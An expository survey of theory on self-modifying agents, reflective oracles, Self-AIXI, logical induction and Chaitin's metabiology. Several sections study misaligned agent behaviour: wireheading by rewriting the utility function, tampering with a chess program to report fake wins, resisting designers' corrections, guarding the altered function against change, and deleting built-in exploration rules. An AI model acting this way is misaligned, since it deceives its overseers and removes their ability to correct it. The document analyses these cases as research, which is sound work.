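The method requires some prior knowledge of the environment. A designer might define utility as the health of a particular person, and the agent must find something in its learned model that matches this description. If nothing matches, the utility function has no meaning. Once an agent in a fully predictable world had learned an accurate model, it would no longer need its observations.

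Such an agent might still modify its utility function and then delude itself. Hibbard therefore considered policies that return both an action and the policy to use next at every step. He proved that an optimal policy of this kind never replaces itself if the environment can't read or change the agent's program and the agent switches only for a strict improvement. For a switch to be strictly better, the new policy would have to do better than the original after some observation. It can't, because the original always chooses the best available combination of action and next policy.

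Without the condition about strict improvement, the proof shows only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Another optimal policy might break a tie by switching, and the result doesn't determine what would happen then.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued informally that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument as theorems and showed when it fails.

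In one model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other names the policy that will choose the next action, for example by giving its program text. The agent chooses among names because, if it could choose among all possible policies, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. In a second model, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its next version acts optimally for that function. This can produce the same changes in behaviour, because any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 for following it and 0 for anything else.

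Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in either model. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, so a program that changes its behaviour after a bad result may still be following the same policy.

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, for some discount factor γ below 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − γ). Let u and π be the present utility function and policy, u′ and π′ the ones after the rewrite, and h the history after the next observation. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by the value they give to an action:

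- Hedonistic: E[u′(h) + γV(h, π)]
- Ignorant: E[u(h) + γV(h, π)]
- Realistic: E[u(h) + γV(h, π′)]

V is the value of the remaining future, computed by the same rule. The hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents judge every step by their present utility function. The ignorant agent assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whereas the realistic agent takes into account that the new policy will choose them.

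For example, suppose a robot looks after a garden and γ is 0.9. Its utility function gives 0.8 for each day it waters the garden and 0 for each day it stands idle. This morning it must choose between two actions, and it waters the garden today either way. "Keep" leaves the utility function permanently unchanged. "Replace" installs a function that gives 1 whatever happens. All behaviour is optimal for the new function, so suppose the robot stands idle from tomorrow on.

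| Agent | Value of "keep" | Value of "replace" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 every day from its new function. The ignorant agent uses the old function and wrongly expects to keep watering. Only the realistic agent foresees that "replace" earns 0.8 today and nothing afterwards. If "replace" also earned an extra 0.1 today, the ignorant agent would always choose it and would receive 0.9 instead of 8.

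An agent needs both parts of the realistic calculation. If it correctly predicted its idle days but judged them by the new function, it would still value "replace" at 10.

### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can always reach the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ) by installing a utility function that is 1 for every history. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it submit a command to change its own utility function. Once it has made this change, it has no reason to play well and may care only about surviving, so that nobody can change the function back.

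For the ignorant agent, changing only the self-modification in an action provably never changes the action's value. The agent can therefore install anything, including a policy that ruins its performance. It may do so by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits.

The theorem about realistic agents is the strongest. If the first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation, then every policy the agent later installs also chooses optimal actions, judged by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step:

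1. Assume that the current policy chooses optimally by the original function.
2. Suppose it installs a successor that would make a worse choice than the original policy after some possible observation.
3. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected utility than the original policy.
4. The current policy could have installed the original policy instead, so its choice was not optimal, which contradicts step 1.

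Unlike Hibbard's result, this one covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. The agent may still rewrite itself, but only in ways that are harmless as judged by its original utility function. A designer therefore doesn't have to forbid self-modification or penalize it in the utility function. Either measure might also rule out useful changes, such as faster code.

The realistic chess agent would not submit the command, because its future version would then lose games. It might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. This tampering would change the agent's observations without changing its utility function, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

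*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) objects that the theorem holds only with probability one, not in every case. The difference matters only if the agent considers some observation impossible. It could then install a successor that responds terribly to that observation without reducing its expected utility. Under the beliefs both papers assume, every finite series of observations has a positive probability, so the two versions of the theorem are equivalent.

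### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem requires an agent that always finds the best action, and such an agent has little reason to rewrite itself. Thinking takes no time in this model, so faster code would not help the agent. An agent that would benefit from faster code has limited computing power, so it probably can't always find the best action.

Tětek and colleagues therefore studied agents that are only nearly rational. An ε-optimiser chooses actions whose expected utility is at most ε below the best possible. If it can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

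min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

which grows exponentially until the agent has lost everything. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent starts with an error of 1% of the maximum value of 10:

| Day | Largest possible expected loss from that day on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.4 |
| 41 | 6.8 |
| 45 | 10 |

The bound comes from discounting. A loss of 10 that begins on day 45 counts as 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097, on day 1, so the agent may treat it as a negligible error. Tětek and colleagues construct a series of policies that comes close to the bound, in which each policy installs the next. With these numbers, the first 44 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action. With γ = 0.99 and the same initial error of 1%, the agent could lose everything by day 460.

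A small average error can also include a large loss in a rare event. An agent might install a successor that earns nothing after an observation that has a 1% probability. With γ = 0.9, the agent would lose 9 of its 10 units if this observation occurred, but only 0.09 units on average.

Tětek and colleagues compare this with an agent that can't modify itself, whose loss stays at ε. This assumes the agent is equally accurate every day, but a fixed policy could also be to work for 44 days and then stop, which would lose just as much. Self-modification matters because it removes a reason to expect constant accuracy. A fixed search procedure that makes small errors today will probably make similar errors next month, but a rewritten agent may use a different procedure by then.

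Whether this deterioration matters also depends on the purpose of the discount factor. Users lose only ε if they really care that much less about later days, but the later losses matter to them if the designer added discounting only to make planning easier. The formula gives the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that typical agents would come close to it. An agent that knew about its own errors might be more careful, but it would also make errors when reasoning about them.

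The other three imperfections, which concern knowledge, are a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, and too low a discount factor. The agent still optimises perfectly for what it believes, so it never installs a successor that it considers worse. Self-modification therefore adds nothing to its worst-case loss, and the loss doesn't grow with time.

With γ = 0.9, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of a possible 10. If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses less than 2. The wrong discount factor can cause a much larger loss. If the right value is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, it can lose about 87 out of a possible 100, because it may give up all later reward for one good week. An agent with all four imperfections can have all these losses at once, but only the loss from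 imperfect optimisation can grow as it rewrites itself.

### Environments that react to the code

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's self-modifications affect its observations only through its later actions. The Simpleton Gambit violates this assumption because the environment reads the agent's code and rewards a particular rewrite.

Suppose a neighbour offers to look after the robot's garden perfectly from tomorrow, which the robot's utility function scores at 1 per day, but only if the robot first installs a program that makes it always stand idle. A realistic robot values accepting at 0.8 + 9 = 9.8 and refusing at 8, so it accepts. The robot uses its original goal to make this decision, and the garden does better than before, although no later version of the robot pursues that goal. Omohundro's argument therefore supports keeping a goal only as long as keeping it is the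 best way to achieve it.

An agent can also gain by committing itself to keep a promise. A seller who can read the agent's code may deliver goods in advance only if the code guarantees payment. After delivery, keeping the money might have higher utility for the agent than paying, so an agent that never modifies itself gets no goods. An agent that can install a policy of paying gets the goods and does better by its present utility function, even though paying will later have lower utility than keeping the money.

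The model also requires the agent to know what each modification does. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The collision changes the rover's future policy, but if the rover's beliefs don't include this effect, even the realistic calculation can't prevent the accident. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI and gives the agent access to more and more of its internal parts. Each part may offer a new shortcut to maximum reward.

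Standard models give the agent a perfect memory of its history. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) instead treat memory as part of the environment, which can change it. They show that in some environments, only truly random behaviour is then optimal. Everitt's theorem doesn't apply to such agents, because its proof assumes that each new policy receives the true history. Other researchers have modelled the whole agent as part of the environment it predicts.

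### When the original goal is wrong

Under the theorem about realistic agents, the agent preserves its original utility function, whether or not it is the right one. If the designers try to correct a mistake in the function, the agent will resist, because it judges the correction by the mistaken function. Everitt and colleagues point out this problem and two related ones.

A realistic agent that is supposed to learn its goals has a reason to stop learning if new evidence replaces its utility function, because its future versions would pursue something else. Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, which Hibbard describes, gives the agent a set of possible utility functions and a probability for each that depends on the evidence. If the agent's fixed goal is to do well by whichever function the evidence supports, further evidence helps it, and it has no reason to stop learning.

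The second concerns exploration. Designers often make an agent take random actions occasionally so that it can discover mistakes in its beliefs. Suppose an agent is certain that one lever gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives nothing, and a built-in rule makes it pull the second lever one time in ten. The agent expects the rule to lower its average reward by 0.05 per pull, so a realistic agent that can rewrite its policy will remove the rule, and will never discover its mistake if the second lever actually gives a reward of 1.

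## Predictors that must predict themselves

An agent that plans to rewrite itself has to predict what the rewritten program will do. The realistic agents of the last section do this, since they value a new policy by the actions it will choose. But the model behind them assumes that the agent has correct beliefs about its successors, without explaining how a predictor could form such beliefs about something as powerful as itself.

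### A truth outside the hypotheses

Solomonoff induction converges because the true source is one of the methods it averages. But suppose a device applies Putnam's construction to the predictor itself, reading each forecast and outputting the less probable bit. The forecasts never become accurate, so no program can generate this sequence, and the predictor's hypotheses do not include the world that contains it. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) notes that someone could do this to a real predictor too.

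More computing power doesn't solve the problem. A halting oracle would let the predictor calculate its forecasts exactly, but the device contains the predictor, so it would need the oracle too. A halting oracle for ordinary programs can't answer questions about programs that use it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the same limitation applies to every oracle with fixed answers.

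A related difficulty arises in game theory. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and learn about each other by Bayes' rule. They proved that if each player's prior gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

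It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain a best response to any belief about which member of the class the opponent uses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The class loses this property if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the opponents it considers, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

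### Oracles that answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way out by letting the oracle toss coins. A question to the oracle names a machine M and a probability p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may toss coins and may use the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is always yes.
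- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is always no.

In all other cases the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability of a yes. If q were above 0.5, the machine would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer no under its second rule, making q zero. If q were below 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer yes under its first rule, making q one. Only q = 0.5 is consistent. The machine then outputs each bit half the time, so neither rule applies and the oracle may answer at random. If the machine asks about 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives q = 0.7.

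The rules also cover machines that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The answer must be yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5. In the version that Kusum uses, the answers switch at a single point between these values, say 0.4, which amounts to dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how a machine can find this point by binary search. The machine then has a complete set of probabilities for M without having run M. It can't tell from them whether M halts, so a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle.

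To see whether such an oracle can exist, we can take the machine that does the opposite and plot the values of q that the rules would allow against its actual value. When q is below 0.5, the rules allow only 1, and when it is above 0.5, they allow only 0. At 0.5 they allow everything from 0 to 1, so the graph has a vertical segment there. This segment crosses the diagonal, where the actual and allowed values are equal, so q = 0.5 is the consistent answer. An oracle with fixed answers can only use q = 0 or q = 1, and neither is consistent, because the rules allow only 1 when q is 0 and only 0 when q is 1.

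In the general proof, which handles all questions together, Fallenstein and colleagues represent a candidate oracle as an infinite list containing the probability of a yes for every question and the probability of a 1 for every machine. For each list, the rules determine a set of allowed replacements. This set is never empty, and it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. If a sequence of lists converges, and a sequence of allowed replacements for them also converges, the limit of the replacements is allowed for the limit of the lists. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some list is an allowed replacement for itself, and such a list describes a reflective oracle.

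This argument doesn't show how to find the list, but Leike and colleagues gave a procedure that converges to such a list. At stage k, the procedure picks answer probabilities for the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), and runs the machines for k steps to check for violations of the rules. When every refinement of an earlier choice leads to a violation, it goes back and changes that choice. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every choice eventually stops changing.

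The resulting oracle is limit-computable, but no reflective oracle is computable. If a program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities, a machine could calculate the probability for a question about itself and do the opposite with certainty, so no answer about that machine would be consistent with the rules.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Reflective Solomonoff induction averages over all machines that can use the oracle, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A machine with the same oracle can compute the resulting forecasts, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor state that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any environment that such a machine can generate. These environments include the device that outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. For that device, the forecast approaches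 0.5 and the bits become random, so the predictor gives the right probabilities but is still wrong about half of the bits.

Being among its own hypotheses also helps with data that have nothing to do with the predictor. Where a rule covers only part of the data, such as every even bit repeating the one before it, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound for ordinary Solomonoff induction grows exponentially with the rule's length. For the reflective version, Kusum proves that the expected total squared error on the bits that the rule covers is at most

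(k + C)(ln 2) / 2,

where k is the length of the rule's description and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The bound therefore grows only linearly with the length of the description, as in the convergence theorem for complete sources.

The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on the odd ones. This hypothesis takes only about k bits to describe, because only the rule has to be specified. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no such hypothesis, because no program can compute the forecasts it would have to copy. Kusum's bound also covers rules that give only a probability, or a range of probabilities, for some of the bits.

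### Agents among equals

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions by asking a single question. Suppose action 0 has an expected utility of 1 and action 1 has 0.75. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375,

and asks whether this is above 0.5. The answer is no, so it takes action 0. If the utilities are equal, the probability is exactly 0.5 and the oracle may pick either action at random. The agent never simulates anyone, so two agents that reason about each other don't fall into an endless loop.

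In the game of matching pennies, the first player wins if both coins show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. If one player were certain to choose heads, the other would exploit it, so the oracle's only consistent answers make both choose heads half the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium of a game also corresponds to some reflective oracle.

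Reflective AIXI extends this to agents that learn about their environment over time, and its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. Leike and colleagues used this construction to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every computable policy and the optimal policies of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the class.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the agents must also learn which game they are playing. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The second wins a third of the rounds and could win all of them by playing the opposite of the first agent's pattern. It never tries this because its prior, like the bad priors that can trap AIXI, makes any departure from "always heads" look disastrous.

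Thompson sampling avoids this trap. From time to time, the agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. If all agents do this, the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of the best response approaches 1, for any ε above zero. Leike and colleagues proved this for every computable game, with policies that are limit-computable. By contrast, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that ordinary AIXI is not limit-computable, although a version optimal to within ε is.

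*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's case of a known, repeated game, where ordinary Bayesian agents converge without Thompson sampling. It also explains why this result doesn't contradict earlier impossibility theorems. One of those theorems requires that for every randomising strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class always picks actions that the randomising one gives a reasonable probability. The reflective class doesn't meet this condition. It contains a strategy that uses the oracle to choose a different action from the first machine on a list in round 1, from the second in round 2, and so on, so every deterministic strategy in the class disagrees with it at some point.

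Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle. For instance, there is no reason to expect two companies' trading programs to coordinate how they resolve ties. The assumption is more plausible for a single agent that predicts its own later choices.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. It keeps a second Bayesian average, over policies, which it updates after each action it takes. Self-AIXI assumes that its later actions will follow this average, rather than being optimal as AIXI assumes, and takes the action with the highest value under that assumption.

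Suppose the agent has two steps left. If it stays where it is, it gets a reward of 0.4 at each step. If it enters a room, it gets nothing at the first step, but at the second it can press one of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. AIXI enters, since 1 is more than the total of 0.8 it would get by staying. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 50% chance of pressing the right button, it values the room at 0.5 and stays. Once its record of good choices in similar situations has raised this estimate above 80%, it enters too.

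Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and the best possible value, both judged by its beliefs about the environment, tends to zero. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. The proof needs two assumptions. First, Self-AIXI's policy must belong to the class it averages over, and Catt and colleagues left constructing a suitable class to future work. Second, the agent's predicted behaviour must not be much further from optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. An agent that kept staying outside the room because it expected to press the wrong button could violate this second assumption.

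Wyeth and colleagues met the first requirement with a reflective oracle, which allows Self-AIXI to belong to its own policy class. They did not address the second, and nobody had proved that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) removes the need for it by making the agent occasionally take a random action, and shows that this agent eventually comes within ε of optimal. But an agent that could edit its own policy might delete this rule, like the realistic agent with the two levers.

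A more direct way to put an agent inside its own model is to predict actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. They tested it on a simple environment that repeats each action back as a reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct rewards falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. An adversary chooses these sequences, so joint AIXI might never produce one itself. If we rescale the predictions for the next symbol to add up to 1, the agent does learn this environment and every other deterministic one.

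### Logical induction

All these agents rely on something that no program can compute. A real program usually doesn't have time to calculate exactly what its successor will do, so it has to treat the result as uncertain. The mathematical statement "This program outputs 1 on input 7" is already either true or false, but a reasoner that hasn't had time to run the program may reasonably give it a probability of 60%. Standard Bayesian probability doesn't allow this, because it assumes that the reasoner knows all logical consequences of its beliefs.

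*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and others, presents a computable algorithm that gives every statement in a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities each day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes the algorithm as a market. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n is the statement's probability that day. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits.

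For example, suppose a program outputs 1 on about a tenth of its inputs, with no pattern that a fast trader could detect. If the market kept pricing "it outputs 1 on input n" at 50 cents, a trader could sell one share for each n, collecting 50 cents and paying out 10 cents on average once the output was known. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so the price of such shares must approach 10 cents.

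According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), Garrabrant's framework values shares in a market by considering every world that is still consistent with basic logic. Even a statement that can't be proved or disproved can therefore have a probability, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A market that paid out only on proofs would estimate only which statements are provable. The difference matters for self-rewriting because a rewrite may be useful even if that can't be proved.

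A logical inductor can also form accurate beliefs about its own prices. One example is the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". Traders would profit by buying if the price were clearly below 50 cents, since the statement would be true, and by selling if it were clearly above, since the statement would be false. The price therefore approaches 50 cents, and no fast trader can tell whether it is above or below 50 cents. A reflective oracle avoids the same paradox by answering at random.

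Since the market is computable, Putnam's construction still gives a sequence on which the market's forecasts always fail. But generating that sequence requires running the market, which takes too long for a polynomial-time trader. The failure doesn't violate the definition because no trader can exploit it in time.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. Suppose a share costs 60 cents today, and current market prices imply that next month it is equally likely to cost 90 or 50 cents. The expected price is then 70 cents, so buying now and selling later would gain 10 cents on average. A trader who kept finding such cases would make unlimited profits, so today's prices must come to match the expected future ones. Similarly, today's price conditional on next month's price being 90 cents is about 90 cents. The Löbian obstacle prevents a formal system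 from trusting its own future proofs in general, but a logical inductor needs only this weaker, statistical trust.

### Deciding on a rewrite

None of this work contains a theorem about when an agent should rewrite itself. Reflective AIXI can predict a successor as powerful as itself, but it has unlimited computing power and so gains nothing from faster code. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. The convergence theorem for Self-AIXI compares that agent with AIXI, whose rule for choosing actions never changes.

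Logical induction accounts for limited computing time, but it produces only beliefs. A designer could combine it with the Gödel machine's target theorem by letting the agent make a rewrite whenever the statement "this rewrite has higher utility than continuing to search" is assigned a probability above 95%. The agent could then adopt good rewrites that it can't prove useful. However, the probabilities improve with feedback on which earlier statements were true. Getting that feedback for a rewrite requires working out what would have happened without it, which may be impossible in a complicated environment.

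A logical inductor's trust in its future beliefs applies to the same algorithm with more time to think, not to a successor that forms its beliefs by another method. The definition of a logical inductor also allows any finite number of badly wrong prices, with no useful limit on when the last one occurs. A forecaster can recover from such errors, but an agent that has overwritten itself because of one may not.

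## Chaitin's programs rewritten by random mutation

A program can improve without choosing its own rewrites if it keeps changing at random and something else discards the changes that don't help. Natural selection works roughly like this, and Gregory Chaitin wanted a mathematical theory of it. Real DNA is too messy to prove theorems about, so he studied randomly changing programs instead and called the subject metabiology.

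Chaitin (2010), in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, follows a single organism, which is a program that takes no input and outputs a whole number. That number is its fitness. Each step goes as follows:

1. Random bits supply a mutation, which is also a program. A particular mutation of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L).
2. The mutation reads the organism's text and outputs a new program.
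3. If the new program outputs a larger number than the old one, it replaces the old one. Otherwise nothing changes.

A mutation can do anything a program can do, from changing one bit to rewriting the whole organism, and short mutations are the most likely. In Chaitin's earlier model of 2009, mutations could only change, delete or insert a few adjacent bits. He could not prove that random progress in that model would build on earlier progress.

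### The Busy Beaver function

Chaitin measures progress with the Busy Beaver function BB(N), the largest number that a program of at most N bits can output. Tibor Radó's 1962 version is the largest number of ones that a machine with a given number of states can write on a blank tape before it stops. According to *The Busy Beaver Game and the Meaning of Life*, a three-state machine that stops writes at most six ones and runs for at most 21 steps.

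BB(N) eventually outgrows every computable function. Suppose some computable function f were at least as large as BB(N) for every N. A program that computes f(N) + 1 needs a fixed number of bits for f and about log N bits for N, which is less than N bits once N is large. It would output a number above BB(N), which contradicts the definition. BB(N) is also closely related to the halting problem. *Physical unknowables* explains that anyone who knew how long the slowest halting N-bit program runs could decide whether any other N-bit program halts by waiting slightly longer. No fixed method can therefore name numbers as large as BB(N) for every N, so the organism never runs out of difficult problems.

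### Exhaustive search

A single mutation can always raise the walk's fitness to BB(N) by replacing the current organism with the best N-bit program. This mutation is N + c bits long for some constant c, so it comes up about once in 2^(N+c) tries, and each further bit of N doubles the expected wait for it.

This is far too slow for biology. A medium-sized protein has about 300 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, which gives 20^300 possible sequences, or about 10^390. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (2018) takes this example from creationist arguments.

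### Choosing the mutations in order

A much faster route uses the halting probability Ω, the chance that random bits form a program that halts:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt.

Suppose we run all programs in parallel and list those that halt in the order they finish. Let Ω_m be the sum of 2^(−length) over the first m programs on the list. If Ω_m is within 2^(−n) of Ω, the halting programs not yet listed contribute less than 2^(−n) in total, so each is longer than n bits. Knowing m therefore lets us solve the halting problem for all programs of up to n bits, by running the programs until the list has m entries. Such an m must be enormous, and Chaitin shows that it is roughly BB(n), apart from a shift in n that grows only like log n.

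An organism can therefore become fit by storing a good lower bound on Ω. Let P(ρ) be the program that adds up the list until the sum reaches ρ and then outputs m, the number of programs it needed. If ρ is larger than Ω, P(ρ) never halts. The mutation M_k takes the current organism's output m, computes Ω_m, and produces P(Ω_m + 2^(−k)).

The first steps are easy to follow with invented values. Suppose Ω is 0.70 and the organism starts by outputting 0. Someone then applies M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on in order:

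| Mutation | New bound ρ | Does P(ρ) halt? | Fitness afterwards | Ω_m afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes | 12 | 0.52 |
| M₂ | 0.52 + 0.25 = 0.77 | No | 12 | 0.52 |
| M₃ | 0.52 + 0.125 = 0.645 | Yes | 3,000 | 0.65 |
| M₄ | 0.65 + 0.0625 = 0.7125 | No | 3,000 | 0.65 |
| M₅ | 0.65 + 0.03125 = 0.68125 | Yes | 1 billion | 0.69 |

After M_k, the gap to Ω is smaller than 2^(−k), whether or not the mutation succeeded. If it failed, adding 2^(−k) overshot Ω, so the gap was already smaller than that. The fitness after N mutations is therefore about BB(N). Chaitin calls this process intelligent design and himself the designer.

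### Cumulative random mutation

In the actual model, the mutations are random. M_k consists of a fixed program and the number k, and writing k in a form that marks its own end takes slightly more than log k bits. M_k therefore comes up about once in every k(log k)^(1+ε) tries, up to a constant factor, for any ε > 0.

The walk has certainly reached its goal once M₁ has come up, then at some later time M₂, and so on up to M_N. Adding the expected waits gives at most about

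N²(log N)^(1+ε)

tries, which lies between N² and N³ for large N. Whatever happens between these mutations does no harm. A change survives only if it increases the number m, and a larger m never makes Ω_m smaller. If M₃ came up first in the example, it would simply raise the bound to 0.125 and leave more for the others to do.

*Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) gives the bound as N²(log N)². With constant factors ignored, reaching BB(1,000) then takes about 100 million random mutations, compared with 1,000 well-chosen mutations or about 10^301 steps of exhaustive search. Chaitin left open whether random mutation is slower than choosing mutations well, because he had proved only an upper bound on the time random mutation takes.

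In this model, the code of P(ρ) stays the same and only the stored number ρ changes. Chaitin therefore built another model to show that structure can evolve too. Its organisms are functions in a simple language with counted loops, and a function is fitter if it grows faster. One loop can double a number, two nested loops give powers of 2, and three give towers of powers. A fixed mutation can read an organism's nesting depth and write a faster-growing function one level deeper. This mutation recurs, so the nesting depth keeps increasing. The depth never falls because functions with fewer levels can't grow as fast.

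For organisms that name infinite ordinal numbers, however, Chaitin could prove only the rate of exhaustive search, and he suspected that progress by random mutation might not accumulate.

### What the oracle contributes

M₂ and M₄ in the example produced organisms that run forever. No program can recognise all such organisms, so Chaitin's model consults an oracle for the halting problem. The model also needs the oracle to skip mutations that themselves run forever. Chaitin considers it acceptable for a proof to use the oracle for organisms but questionable to use it for mutations.

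The theorem about random mutation would be false without an oracle. Suppose an ordinary program could carry out the walk by tossing coins, always finished each try, and had some chance of reaching BB(N) within N³ tries. Another program could then go through every possible result of the tosses, as with a gate that tosses coins, and output the largest number reached. That number would be at least BB(N), which is impossible because no computable function is always at least as large as BB(N).

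The organism's uncomputable knowledge therefore comes from the oracle. Each yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit of Ω, and Chaitin notes that a faster gain would make it possible to compress Ω, which is incompressible.

The rates are also measured in mutations rather than computing steps. M_k has to run the current organism to the end before it can improve on it, and an organism with fitness near BB(1,000) runs for longer than any practical computation. Even with an oracle, the later tries out of the hundred million would therefore take too long to carry out.

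### Time limits instead of an oracle

In *The "paradox" of computability*, Abrahão (2016) replaces the oracle with a computable time limit. Programs inside the system that don't finish within the limit count as having output 0. The Busy Beaver Plus function is one more than the largest number that any program of at most N bits outputs within its limit.

Suppose a program of L bits may run for 2^L steps. An outside computer can find Busy Beaver Plus for N = 20 by running every program of up to 20 bits to its limit. This takes about 1.5 trillion steps, or 24 minutes at a billion steps per second. But a 20-bit program inside the system gets only about a million steps, and no program inside the system can compute the function for every N. The proof resembles the one for BB(N). For large N, such a program and its input N together have fewer than N bits, so Busy Beaver Plus exceeds the program's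 output.

In *Relativizing an incompressible number and an incompressible function through subrecursive extensions*, Abrahão (2016) constructs a system in which inside programs can still reach individual values by using lower bounds on a time-limited version of Ω. The shortest program that reaches the value for N has more than N bits and at most 2N + C, where C is a constant. Abrahão reports that, with these replacements, evolution inside the system is as fast as in Chaitin's models, with both chosen and random mutations.

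The relative rates of progress therefore still hold without an oracle, but the progress is no longer absolutely uncomputable, because an outside program with more time can routinely compute what no inside program could.

### Which states will be adapted?

Researchers in artificial life look for open-ended evolution, in which new and sometimes more complex organisms keep appearing. Requiring only that complexity always rises again at some later time is too weak. If complexity were measured by Kolmogorov complexity, K, a program that counts 1, 2, 3, … would meet this requirement, because K has no upper limit on the whole numbers.

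Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, therefore use measures that assign low complexity to random strings. One of them, sophistication, splits a near-shortest description of an object into a program, which captures the object's structure, and an input, which holds the rest, and counts only the program's length. The results of a million coin tosses have very low sophistication because a short program that copies its input can produce them. In strong open-ended evolution, such a measure must keep growing without large drops.

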